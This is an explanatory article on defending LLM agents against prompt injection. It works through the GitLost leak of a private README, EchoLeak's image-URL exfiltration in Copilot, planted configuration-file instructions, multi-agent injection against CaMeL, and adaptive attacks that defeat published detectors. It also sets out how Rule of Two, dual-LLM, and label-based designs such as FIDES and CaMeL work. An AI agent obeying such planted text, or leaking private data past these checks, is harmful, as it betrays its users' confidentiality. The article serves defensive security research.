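Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages an inbox. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to him. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties:

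| Properties kept | Restriction on Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads email only from trusted senders | The spam never enters the context |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data | It has nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The private messages don't reach the attacker |

Property C is broader than the matching part of Willison's trifecta because it includes *changing state*, which means making a lasting change to a system, such as deleting a file or accepting new code. Suppose an agent reads strangers' issues and can delete code in a private repository, but can't send anything outside. It lacks the lethal trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties, and a stranger might persuade it to delete the code. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos,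 McKerchar therefore describes Meta's rule as a generalisation of Willison's idea. Meta's rule is stricter than necessary for someone concerned only with leaks.

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent could search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because an attacker's text may still be in the context. If the agent could communicate again after reading private data, it could follow the attacker's instructions and send that data out.

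Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule in which any two properties together are "Safe". In its own text, Meta is more cautious. It presents the rule as a supplement to *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access its task requires, and says that a design can follow the rule and still fail if, for instance, a user confirms a warning without reading it.

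### Narrower credentials and separate sessions

The simplest way to remove private reads on GitHub is to give the agent a token that covers a single repository. In the discussion where miki123211 proposed the two-capability limit, another commenter noted that GitHub already offers such tokens and that the Invariant attack would have failed if the agent had used one. The commenter thought a token for a whole account was dangerous to create at all, let alone to give to Claude.

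Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid. A developer with ten repositories would have to change the token each time the agent switched to a different one, whereas the one-repository rule lets the agent work on any of them, one per session. The token is harder to get around, though, because GitHub checks it on every request, while the rule works only if every tool call passes through Invariant's software.

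Malhotra, whom InfoQ quotes on GitLost, argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, and that it held only as long as every reader was a human employee. An agent that takes requests from strangers doesn't meet that condition. GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows assumes that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". On that assumption, a workflow that answers the public should have a token that covers only what the public can already read.

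*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises developers never to give an agent more access than its user has, and to reduce that access further where they can. When an agent answers public issues, its user is in effect the stranger who opened the issue. This advice is much the same as Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

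Organisations that need agents for both public and private work can split the work between two workflows. The public one uses a token for the public repository to sort and answer new issues. The private one starts only when an employee requests it. It can read private repositories, but it can write only to places the public can't see. If something from the private session belongs in the public thread, the employee posts it himself.

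The private workflow may still need to read the public issue, for instance to diagnose a reported fault. The stranger's text then enters a session that can read private files, but the agent has no way to publish them. If the workflow can also change the private code, the stranger might still get the agent to damage it. Such a workflow has all three of Meta's properties, so Meta's rule would require an employee to approve the changes.

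### A reader without tools

Another option is to let one model read untrusted text and a different model act. Willison (2023) proposed this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before he described the trifecta. In his design, a *privileged* model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models.

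Suppose the user asks for a summary of his latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it under a name, such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

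An attacker's instructions in the email might spoil the summary, but they can't reach the model that has the tools.

Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may pass its answer directly to the privileged one if the answer has to come from a fixed list, such as "bug", "question" and "other", because the controller can reject anything else. An attacker can influence which word the quarantined model returns, but he can't add a sentence. The designer can also check in advance how the agent will respond to each word.

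Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that looks for invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no when asked if it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file sent to the accountants, as they could with a real invoice, but the file can't change how the agent treats any other file.

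The protection weakens as the answers get longer. The same researchers suggest that, for a programming agent, a quarantined model could turn unfamiliar documentation into a strict technical description, with function names of no more than 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this, but they could make a stronger claim about a yes-or-no answer. The agent also loses the documentation's explanations and examples.

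The quarantined model can also cause a leak if it receives private data along with the attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a quarantined model that drafts an email reply. The attacker's text could cause it to hide sensitive information in the draft, which the privileged model would then send without reading. A quarantined model therefore shouldn't receive private data if its output may end up in public.

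Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. Google DeepMind's later design, CaMeL, addresses a flaw in his proposal.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can guarantee this, so their six patterns restrict agents to particular kinds of work.

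In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent decides which tools it will call before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The agent plans to read today's calendar and then email John Doe. Instructions that an attacker has put in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, because the agent chose the actions and the recipient before it read the calendar.

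Even with the plan, an attacker can still change what the email says, because the agent writes it after reading the calendar. A fixed list of tools can also leave too much undecided. The researchers describe a file assistant that has committed in advance to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker's text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

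This weakness matters for an agent that answers public issues. If its plan is to read the issue, read whichever file the issue asks about and post a reply, Noma's request fits the plan. The plan prevents the leak only if it also specifies which repository the agent may read, and a narrow token does that more simply. Plan-then-execute better suits tasks in which the user names the source and the recipient at the start, such as sending the schedule to John Doe.

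### GitLost under two of these designs

In Noma's run, poc was the public repository and testlocal was the private one. The table goes through that run and compares it with what would have happened if Noma had used a token for poc alone, or a quarantined reader.

| Step in Noma's run | With a token for poc alone | With a quarantined reader |
|---|---|---|
| The issue enters the agent's context | No change | **The leak stops here:** the agent receives only a category |
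| The agent reads the README in poc | No change | The agent has no request to act on |
| The agent reads the README in testlocal | **The leak stops here:** GitHub denies access | The agent has no request to act on |
| The agent posts a public comment | The comment contains nothing from testlocal | The agent posts a prewritten reply |

With the narrower token, the model may still treat the third item on the list as part of the job and call the file-reading tool for testlocal. But GitHub returns no file, because the token doesn't cover that repository. The agent can still deal with the other two items, and it would probably say that it couldn't find the third file.

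The credential to narrow is the tool server's separate token. Tightening the permissions in Noma's workflow file would have made no difference.

With the quarantined reader, the issue goes to a model that has no tools and can answer only "bug", "change request", "question" or "other". The controller checks the answer and passes it to the agent, which chooses the matching prewritten reply. The agent never receives the name testlocal or the request to read its README, so it makes no private read even if its token covers the whole organisation. The attacker can at most cause the agent to choose the wrong reply. Keeping the broad token is still a risk, because if the developer later passes the issue's title to the agent as well, an attacker can put the payload there.

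The quarantined reader also removes most of the agent's usefulness. The agent can't answer a harmless question about what is in the public poc README, because it never learns what the writer asked. The narrower token blocks access to the private file but still lets the agent answer that question, so it is the better choice for a workflow like Noma's.

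## Enforcing separation with labels on data

A narrow token blocks an agent from private repositories for the whole session, even for work that would never reach the public. *Information flow control* is more selective. It lets a session both read private data and write publicly, and blocks only the writes that would carry private data to a public place. Software outside the model enforces this by labeling data and comparing the labels each time the agent reads or writes.

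### Origins in military computing

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on a United States Air Force project, described a system in which every user and file has a secrecy level. A user can't read files above his level. He also can't write to files below it, because he might copy secrets into them. A few years later Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect *integrity*, the trustworthiness of data. In his model, a program that handles trusted data can't read from less trusted sources, and a less trusted program can't write to trusted files.

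Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model generalised these levels. In a lattice, any two labels have a *join*, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. The system gives anything made from two sources the join of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of the two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, places current agent defences in this tradition.

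In 1997 Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed decentralised labels, which let each data owner set their own restrictions without a central authority to rank everything. This suits a site like GitHub, where many organisations own repositories and none has authority over the others.

### The read and write rules

GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a decentralised system for Agentic Workflows. Every session and every item of data has two labels, each a set of tags. The *secrecy label*, S, records where data came from, and the *integrity label*, I, records how far its source is trusted. A session's integrity label sets the minimum integrity required of the data it reads.

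| Operation | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| The session reads an item | S(item) ⊆ S(session) | I(item) ⊇ I(session) |
| The session writes to an item | S(session) ⊆ S(item) | I(item) ⊆ I(session) |

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of or equal to", and ⊇ is the reverse. For secrecy, a session can read an item only if the session already has all of the item's tags, and it can write only to places that have all of the session's tags. These are Bell and LaPadula's rules with sets of tags instead of levels, and the integrity column adapts Biba's rules in the same way.

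A program called a *guard* attaches the tags to data from a particular source. For example, the guard for GitHub can use a comment's metadata to identify its author as a collaborator on the project. A second program, the *reference monitor*, then compares the sets and blocks or filters the tool call. It treats the tags as arbitrary strings, so GitHub can write a guard for Jira without changing the monitor.

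### GitLost under the rules

In Noma's run, the README in testlocal would have the secrecy label {testlocal}. The public issue would have the empty label {}, since anyone can read it.

If the session's secrecy label is also empty, the agent can't read the private file, because {testlocal} is not a subset of {}. It can still read the README in poc and post a comment about it, since neither has any tags. The result is the same as with a token for poc alone, even if the actual token covers the whole organisation.

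Now suppose the session's label is {testlocal}. The agent can read the private file but can't post the comment, because the write rule requires {testlocal} ⊆ {}, which is false. It could write the same text in an issue inside testlocal, because that issue's label includes the tag. Some systems instead start the session with an empty label and add a tag whenever the agent reads something private. The private read then succeeds, and the comment fails for the same reason.

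The integrity rule could have stopped the run earlier. If the operator sets the session's minimum to {approved}, the monitor removes a stranger's issue, which lacks that tag, before the model receives it. The agent then can't answer honest strangers either. If the operator lowers the minimum to {} to let the agent answer them, the write rule still prevents the session from changing anything with a higher integrity label, such as code that the maintainers have already accepted.

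The wording of the issue doesn't affect any of this, whether it includes "Additionally", a threat, text in a foreign language or invisible characters. An innocent question about testlocal would get the same refusal.

But the checks are only as reliable as the labels. If an employee pastes private text into a public repository, the guard will label that text public from then on.

### GitHub's integrity filter

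GitHub put the integrity half of this system into use first. Its filter sorts content into levels according to the author's relationship with the repository and whether a maintainer has endorsed the content:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted code changes and the project's main line of code |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
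| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users on a block list |

A workflow's author chooses the lowest level the agent may read. GitHub suggests "merged" for an agent that reviews code and "unapproved" for one that sorts incoming issues. Maintainers can also raise a single item to "approved" with a label or an emoji. A thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up, and nothing can promote a blocked user.

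With these endorsements, the filter again depends on a person's judgment of the text. Noma's issue looked like a routine note from a vice-president, and a maintainer who gave it a thumbs-up would have raised it to "approved". The filter covers GitHub's tool server and command-line program, so a workflow that copies an issue straight into the agent's instructions may bypass it.

An agent that answers the public can't use a high floor. An older filter in the same product, GitHub's lockdown mode (unrelated to OpenAI's), hides everything in a public repository except items from users who can change its code. GitHub's documentation lists sorting and planning issues among the uses for which a workflow author can safely turn it off, if the workflow has other controls.

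In a workflow like Noma's, those other controls would have to include secrecy labels. But in June 2026, the month before GitLost, GitHub labelled and tracked data from private repositories without stopping it from reaching unauthorised destinations. GitHub said that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The filter's separate list of permitted repositories did offer an author some protection, since its "public" setting excludes all private ones. GitHub has since added a control on private-to-public flows.

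### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built by Microsoft researchers that enforces integrity and secrecy labels on data. The integrity label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label lists who may read it.

The main difficulty is that a language model mixes everything in its context. If one untrusted email enters, any later tool call might depend on it, so the whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this with a version of the dual-model pattern that hides data behind a variable name only when the data's label is stricter than the context's.

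Suppose the user asks for a summary of his three latest emails as a Slack message to a colleague:

1. The model asks for the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable, because outsiders wrote it.
2. The model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and gives it the join of the labels of everything used to make it.
3. The model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. FIDES checks the labels, fills in the summary and sends the message.

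The check in step 3 can apply two policies. One permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the data it uses came from trusted sources. The other permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. A developer can require either or both, and can exempt particular parts of a call, such as the body of the message above.

Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the planning model needs a yes-or-no answer for each email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to that answer and label it as carrying a single bit, and a policy can then let the planning model use it. The planning model can also open a variable in full, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policies restrict later actions based on that label.

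Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks hidden in the data. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded when they combined them with the tasks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
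|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks provide the security, since they stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables mainly recovers some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent's usefulness falls from 84% to 42% when the checks are on, while FIDES reaches 50%. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

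The zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scorer recorded as successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers rejected these after reading the runs. The scorer sometimes counted an attack that the policy had blocked. More importantly, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore fitted the test exactly, whereas a company has to choose its labels before it knows where an attacker will write.

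Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy blocked these as intended, because the file was untrusted. An agent that answers strangers' issues has the same problem, because the request it is supposed to carry out is in untrusted text.

If labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means that private data can't pass directly into a place where unauthorised people can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent posts a comment only when a private file mentions a merger, the comment reveals that the file mentions one, even if it contains none of the file's text. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would more or less forbid public writes after any private read.

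### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL in spring 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL paper with exposing a flaw in his dual-model pattern. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, but if an attacker has edited them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there without having read the attacker's text.

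CaMeL deals with such a request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for it in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. When a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter sends that text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. The address has the same untrusted origin as the notes.
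4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to those records. A policy might allow an email only to a known address and ask the user about any other.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, while FIDES chooses one action at a time. Fixing the plan gives CaMeL *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a branch that the privileged model didn't write. Preventing leaks through permitted steps, such as the email to Bob, depends on the policies in step 4, which somebody has to write and maintain. Willison, with two decades in application security, says he still struggles with such policies.

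*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL, says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but later tests suggest that its results depend heavily on whether its policies are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. It also describes a gap in how CaMeL tracks secret data. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, and a later line can send an email that depends on the flag. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get the privileged model to write such a program without being able to reach that model, so I would count the gap as a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee and not as a practical attack.

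A second weakness appears when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents, each protected by CaMeL, were asked to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicants' database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the instruction in it, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. Anthropic had the same problem with delegation in auto mode.

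The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no data policies, so the results measure how well CaMeL protects the plan and provide little evidence about leaks through permitted steps.

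### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL and also designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that programs in this language don't leak data through untracked steps, including the kind of untaken branch described above, though the proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. Any deliberate relaxation of the label rules has to appear as an explicit command in the program, where a reviewer can find it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Theirs is probably the strongest guarantee available for this kind of agent, though the task-completion result comes from only one of the benchmark's four settings.

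Microsoft's successor to FIDES focuses on usefulness. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels because they compared a labelled agent working alone with an unprotected agent free to do anything. In practice, many unprotected agents have to ask a person before each consequential action, while a labelled agent has to ask only when an action breaks a policy.

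The PRUDENTIA agent receives the policies in advance and takes them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to stop for approval at every consequential action. The comparison assumes that people asked for approval will catch attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved dangerous commands, which makes that assumption doubtful. If human approval is unreliable, an agent that needs less of it has a further advantage.

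Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in forum posts on a copy of Reddit and in issues on a copy of GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. On GitLab, 14.6% to 29.2% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. The test resembles GitLost, except that the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. PRUDENTIA could do both without reading the untrusted text, which an agent that answers questions has to read.

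*APPA* (2026) keeps strict labels, but after a block it searches for a permitted alternative so that the task doesn't automatically fail. CaMeL's policies judge each tool call separately, so *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about whole runs.

### Label creep

A label normally only gets stricter as an agent works. In the GitLost example, a session that had read testlocal couldn't post even a harmless answer about the login page, because the private file might have influenced the answer. As the agent reads from more private sources, it collects more tags and soon can write almost nowhere, a problem called *label creep*.

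This problem is less severe in ordinary programs, because software can often trace which variable affected which result. There is no reliable way to tell which parts of a language model's context produced a sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses softer labels that estimate how much each source contributed. These would release more harmless text, but an estimate can be wrong, so they would lose the firm guarantee that is the reason for using labels.

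Dividing the work among agents helps somewhat, since each has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulation without language models. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up running under the sensitive label. Direct links between agents reduced the spread because data didn't have to pass through an intermediary and taint it. Using more agents also helped, though the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

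Gathering the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread, which supports splitting public and private work between two workflows. But no arrangement eliminated the spread, partly because agents in the model never forget and nothing can lower a label. Real systems without a way to lower labels would have the same problem.

### Declassification

Label-based systems usually allow exceptions through *declassification*, the deliberate release of data that its label would otherwise restrict. For example, an employee declassifies a private session's answer by reading it and posting it in the public thread. The counterpart for integrity is *endorsement*, in which someone decides to treat untrusted data as trusted, as a maintainer does by giving a thumbs-up on GitHub.

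Endorsement can save the user many interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, which a user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. But they left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether private data should be released depends so much on where it is going. They prefer to ask the user about each message.

A rule can also release data automatically, but a small choice in how the rule is written can undo the protection. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if the recipients may read it *or* if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, since the user presumably meant to share the data if no attacker influenced the decision. But an agent might hide a stranger's issue in a variable, look up whichever file the issue names, and post the result. The decision to post came from the operator's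 instructions, so the private README could go out unless the rule also required the text to come from trusted sources. Public comments need the stricter rule that everyone who can read the thread must already be allowed to read the data.

Another option is to let a model decide whether to release data when the recipient's status is unclear. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks private records strictly and runs a content checker when an agent tries to send such a recipient something derived from them. This is still content inspection and is prone to the same errors, but labels determine when the checker runs and what it receives. Unlike GitHub's detection model, FlowSeal's checker receives the private records along with the outgoing text, so it can compare the two and may catch a paraphrase.

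## Can a filter recognise a harmful request worded like an ordinary one?

Most filters don't receive the private records that FlowSeal's checker does, so they can inspect only a request's wording. In GitLost, the request was polite and contained no threats or code.

If an employee had asked for the testlocal README in the same words in a private thread, and the agent had answered there, that would have been an ordinary use of the agent. The two cases differ only in who asked and who could see the answer.

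A filter that receives only the sentence has to return the same verdict for the employee and the stranger. It must either block the request, which stops the employee from doing his work, or allow it, which gives the stranger the file. Better training doesn't remove this choice, because the filter's input doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

Many attacks are easier to recognise. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from the Gray Swan competition by strategy. The three most successful strategies were inserting fake reasoning for the agent to continue, telling it to skip its safety checks, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. Each worked about 4% of the time, and a classifier can learn to recognise all three. But an attacker blocked by such a classifier can switch to something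 blander. GitHub calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers rephrase their payloads, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. Maintainers also have to decide how strict a filter can be before its false alarms make the agent unusable.

Harmful requests are hardest to catch when they look like part of the user's task. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to detect whether outside text caused a tool call. The defence has trouble when the attacker's request resembles a step towards the user's goal, because the agent will often take such a step with little prompting.

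### Adding the source and the destination

The sentence doesn't show that the writer has no role in the organisation, that testlocal is private, or that the thread is public. A filter that also received these facts could tell the stranger from the employee.

A filter that uses the source and destination is still at least partly inspecting content if changing only the wording can change its verdict, because an attacker can then search for wording that works. Otherwise, it is a form of architectural separation. GitHub's integrity filter is architectural separation when it decides by an author's role. The destination check in Claude Code's auto mode is at least partly content inspection, because a model weighs the destination along with everything else.

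A mixed filter makes sense when the facts alone don't settle whether to allow a request. For example, an employee might ask an agent to turn a private design document into public release notes, and only his words show that he means to publish some of it. In GitLost the facts were enough, so the stranger's wording could only have misled a model that also considered it.

Information about the source also has to be correct. *GitInject* tested eleven kinds of attack on working GitHub workflows from four AI providers. Some attacks put the same instruction in two places: the description of a proposed code change and a configuration file added by that change. Programming agents treat such files as standing instructions from the project's owner, even when an outsider has just added them. Among the seven models that obeyed a configuration file at least once, the instruction worked in the file but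 failed in the description in 10 of 14 comparisons.

Rewording made no difference in a smaller test on one Claude model. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two payloads. All twenty worked in the configuration file and none worked in the description. The Claude model evidently took the source into account, but the workflow had given it the wrong source.

One of those payloads was as bland as Noma's, and nothing in it would look odd in a real project. It was a file saying that a separate security team reviews a certain kind of comparison in the code, so the reviewing agent needn't mention it. Claude reported a security flaw when the file was absent but left it out when the file was present.

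*GitInject* also includes a leak much like GitLost. An issue worded as a routine diagnostic request led an agent called Cline, running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, to post a list of the owner's private repositories. But six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every payload in an issue or a description, apart from one meant only to run up the owner's bill. One refused payload was a request for the workflow's token disguised as a security audit. These refusals are good evidence that developers have made the obvious route harder, but weaker evidence about polite requests for ordinary files. The researchers also ran each attack only five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

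### Scanning what goes out

A scanner that checks outgoing data doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the request. But it still has to recognise the private data, and a salary, a diagnosis or a merger date has no fixed format like a password's.

An organisation could compare outgoing text with its private files. That would catch a copied README, but an attacker could avoid the check by asking for a summary or a translation, which language models produce easily. A second model that compared meanings instead of words might catch the summary, but it would have more trouble with a code that only the attacker understood.

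Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no inspector can fully solve this problem by judging outputs according to their meaning. They describe an inspector as a rule that lets a message through if it belongs to a set *P* of permitted messages, and otherwise replaces it. Their proof makes three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes, such as a cipher.
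2. The recipient may know how to reverse the rewriting, but the inspector doesn't know which one he has in mind.
3. If a message is forbidden, so is any rewriting of it that the recipient can reverse.

For any permitted message, such as "The login page uses style.css", and any forbidden one, such as "The merger is on Friday", some reversible rewriting turns the forbidden message into the permitted one. The inspector can't rule out that the recipient is using that rewriting, so by the third assumption it must forbid the permitted message too. The same argument applies to every other permitted message, so the set *P* must contain either every possible message or none.

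The proof is sound, but its assumptions describe the worst case. Glukhov and colleagues point out that language models make mistakes in complicated rewritings. The proof also covers only inspectors that check the output alone. A stranger who wants an answer in cipher normally has to ask for one in his issue, and an inspector that also reads the issue may detect the request.

Glukhov and colleagues reply that inspecting inputs is also limited, because instructions can amount to a computer program, and by Rice's theorem (1953) no general method can determine from a program's text how it will behave. This objection seems fairly weak for an agent that answers questions about a login page, because the inspector could reject anything that looks like a program without making the agent much less useful.

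They also describe *mosaic prompts*, in which an attacker collects harmless pieces in separate sessions and assembles them himself. In the extreme case, the agent can give only two replies, and the attacker has it use one for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, the 20-character line "Developer test local" from the leaked README would take 160 replies. A limit on replies per account would make this very slow.

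Glukhov and colleagues wrote mostly about users who ask a model for forbidden material. Their argument also applies to public issues, because the stranger who writes the request also reads the answer and can decode any cipher he asked for. Glukhov and colleagues propose access control, which limits what untrusted people can reach through the model. A session that never reads a private file can't leak its contents, even in cipher.

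### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-known case in which ordinary wording got past a commercial injection classifier. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something internal, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The email leads Copilot to include in its answer an image whose web address contains private data. The employee's program loads the image automatically, without a click, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

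Microsoft had a classifier to catch such emails, and Reddy and Gujral write that it would have flagged a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. The researchers who wrote the attack email worded it as a request to the human recipient and gave compliance as the reason. Many real office emails are worded that way, and the classifier let this one through.

Two more defences then failed. An output filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but one of Microsoft's own approved services would fetch any address it received. Because this last defence restricted destinations rather than wording, EchoLeak counts against careless separation as well as against text filters.

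Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Like GitLost, the case shows that a leak was possible. Reddy and Gujral don't say how many wordings the classifier caught before one got through, so its error rate can't be calculated from this case.

### Attackers who revise their attempts

Researchers often estimate an error rate by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. This favours the defence, whose designers may have trained it on similar examples. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises based on how the defence responded.

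Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, so some worked for companies that have an interest in such defences working.

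For agents, Nasr and colleagues mainly used an automated search. One model writes several versions of an injection, and the defended agent runs with each. Another model scores how close each came to succeeding, and the first model uses the scores and the agent's responses to write new versions. The search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows AgentDojo results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first four defences are injection detectors. The last, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls.

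| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard was the most effective at stopping attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed, but it stopped almost no attacks. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 49% of the time with PIGuard.

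Many of the successful injections read like office notes. One that got past Protect AI's detector said company policy required deleting a temporary file whenever somebody moved a meeting. Nasr and colleagues think a detector couldn't catch such notes without flagging many more harmless ones.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one participant succeeded in each.

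These attackers had advantages that a stranger on GitHub lacks. Their search received each detector's confidence score, which showed whether it was getting closer to success. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much computation that would take. The models also date from 2025.

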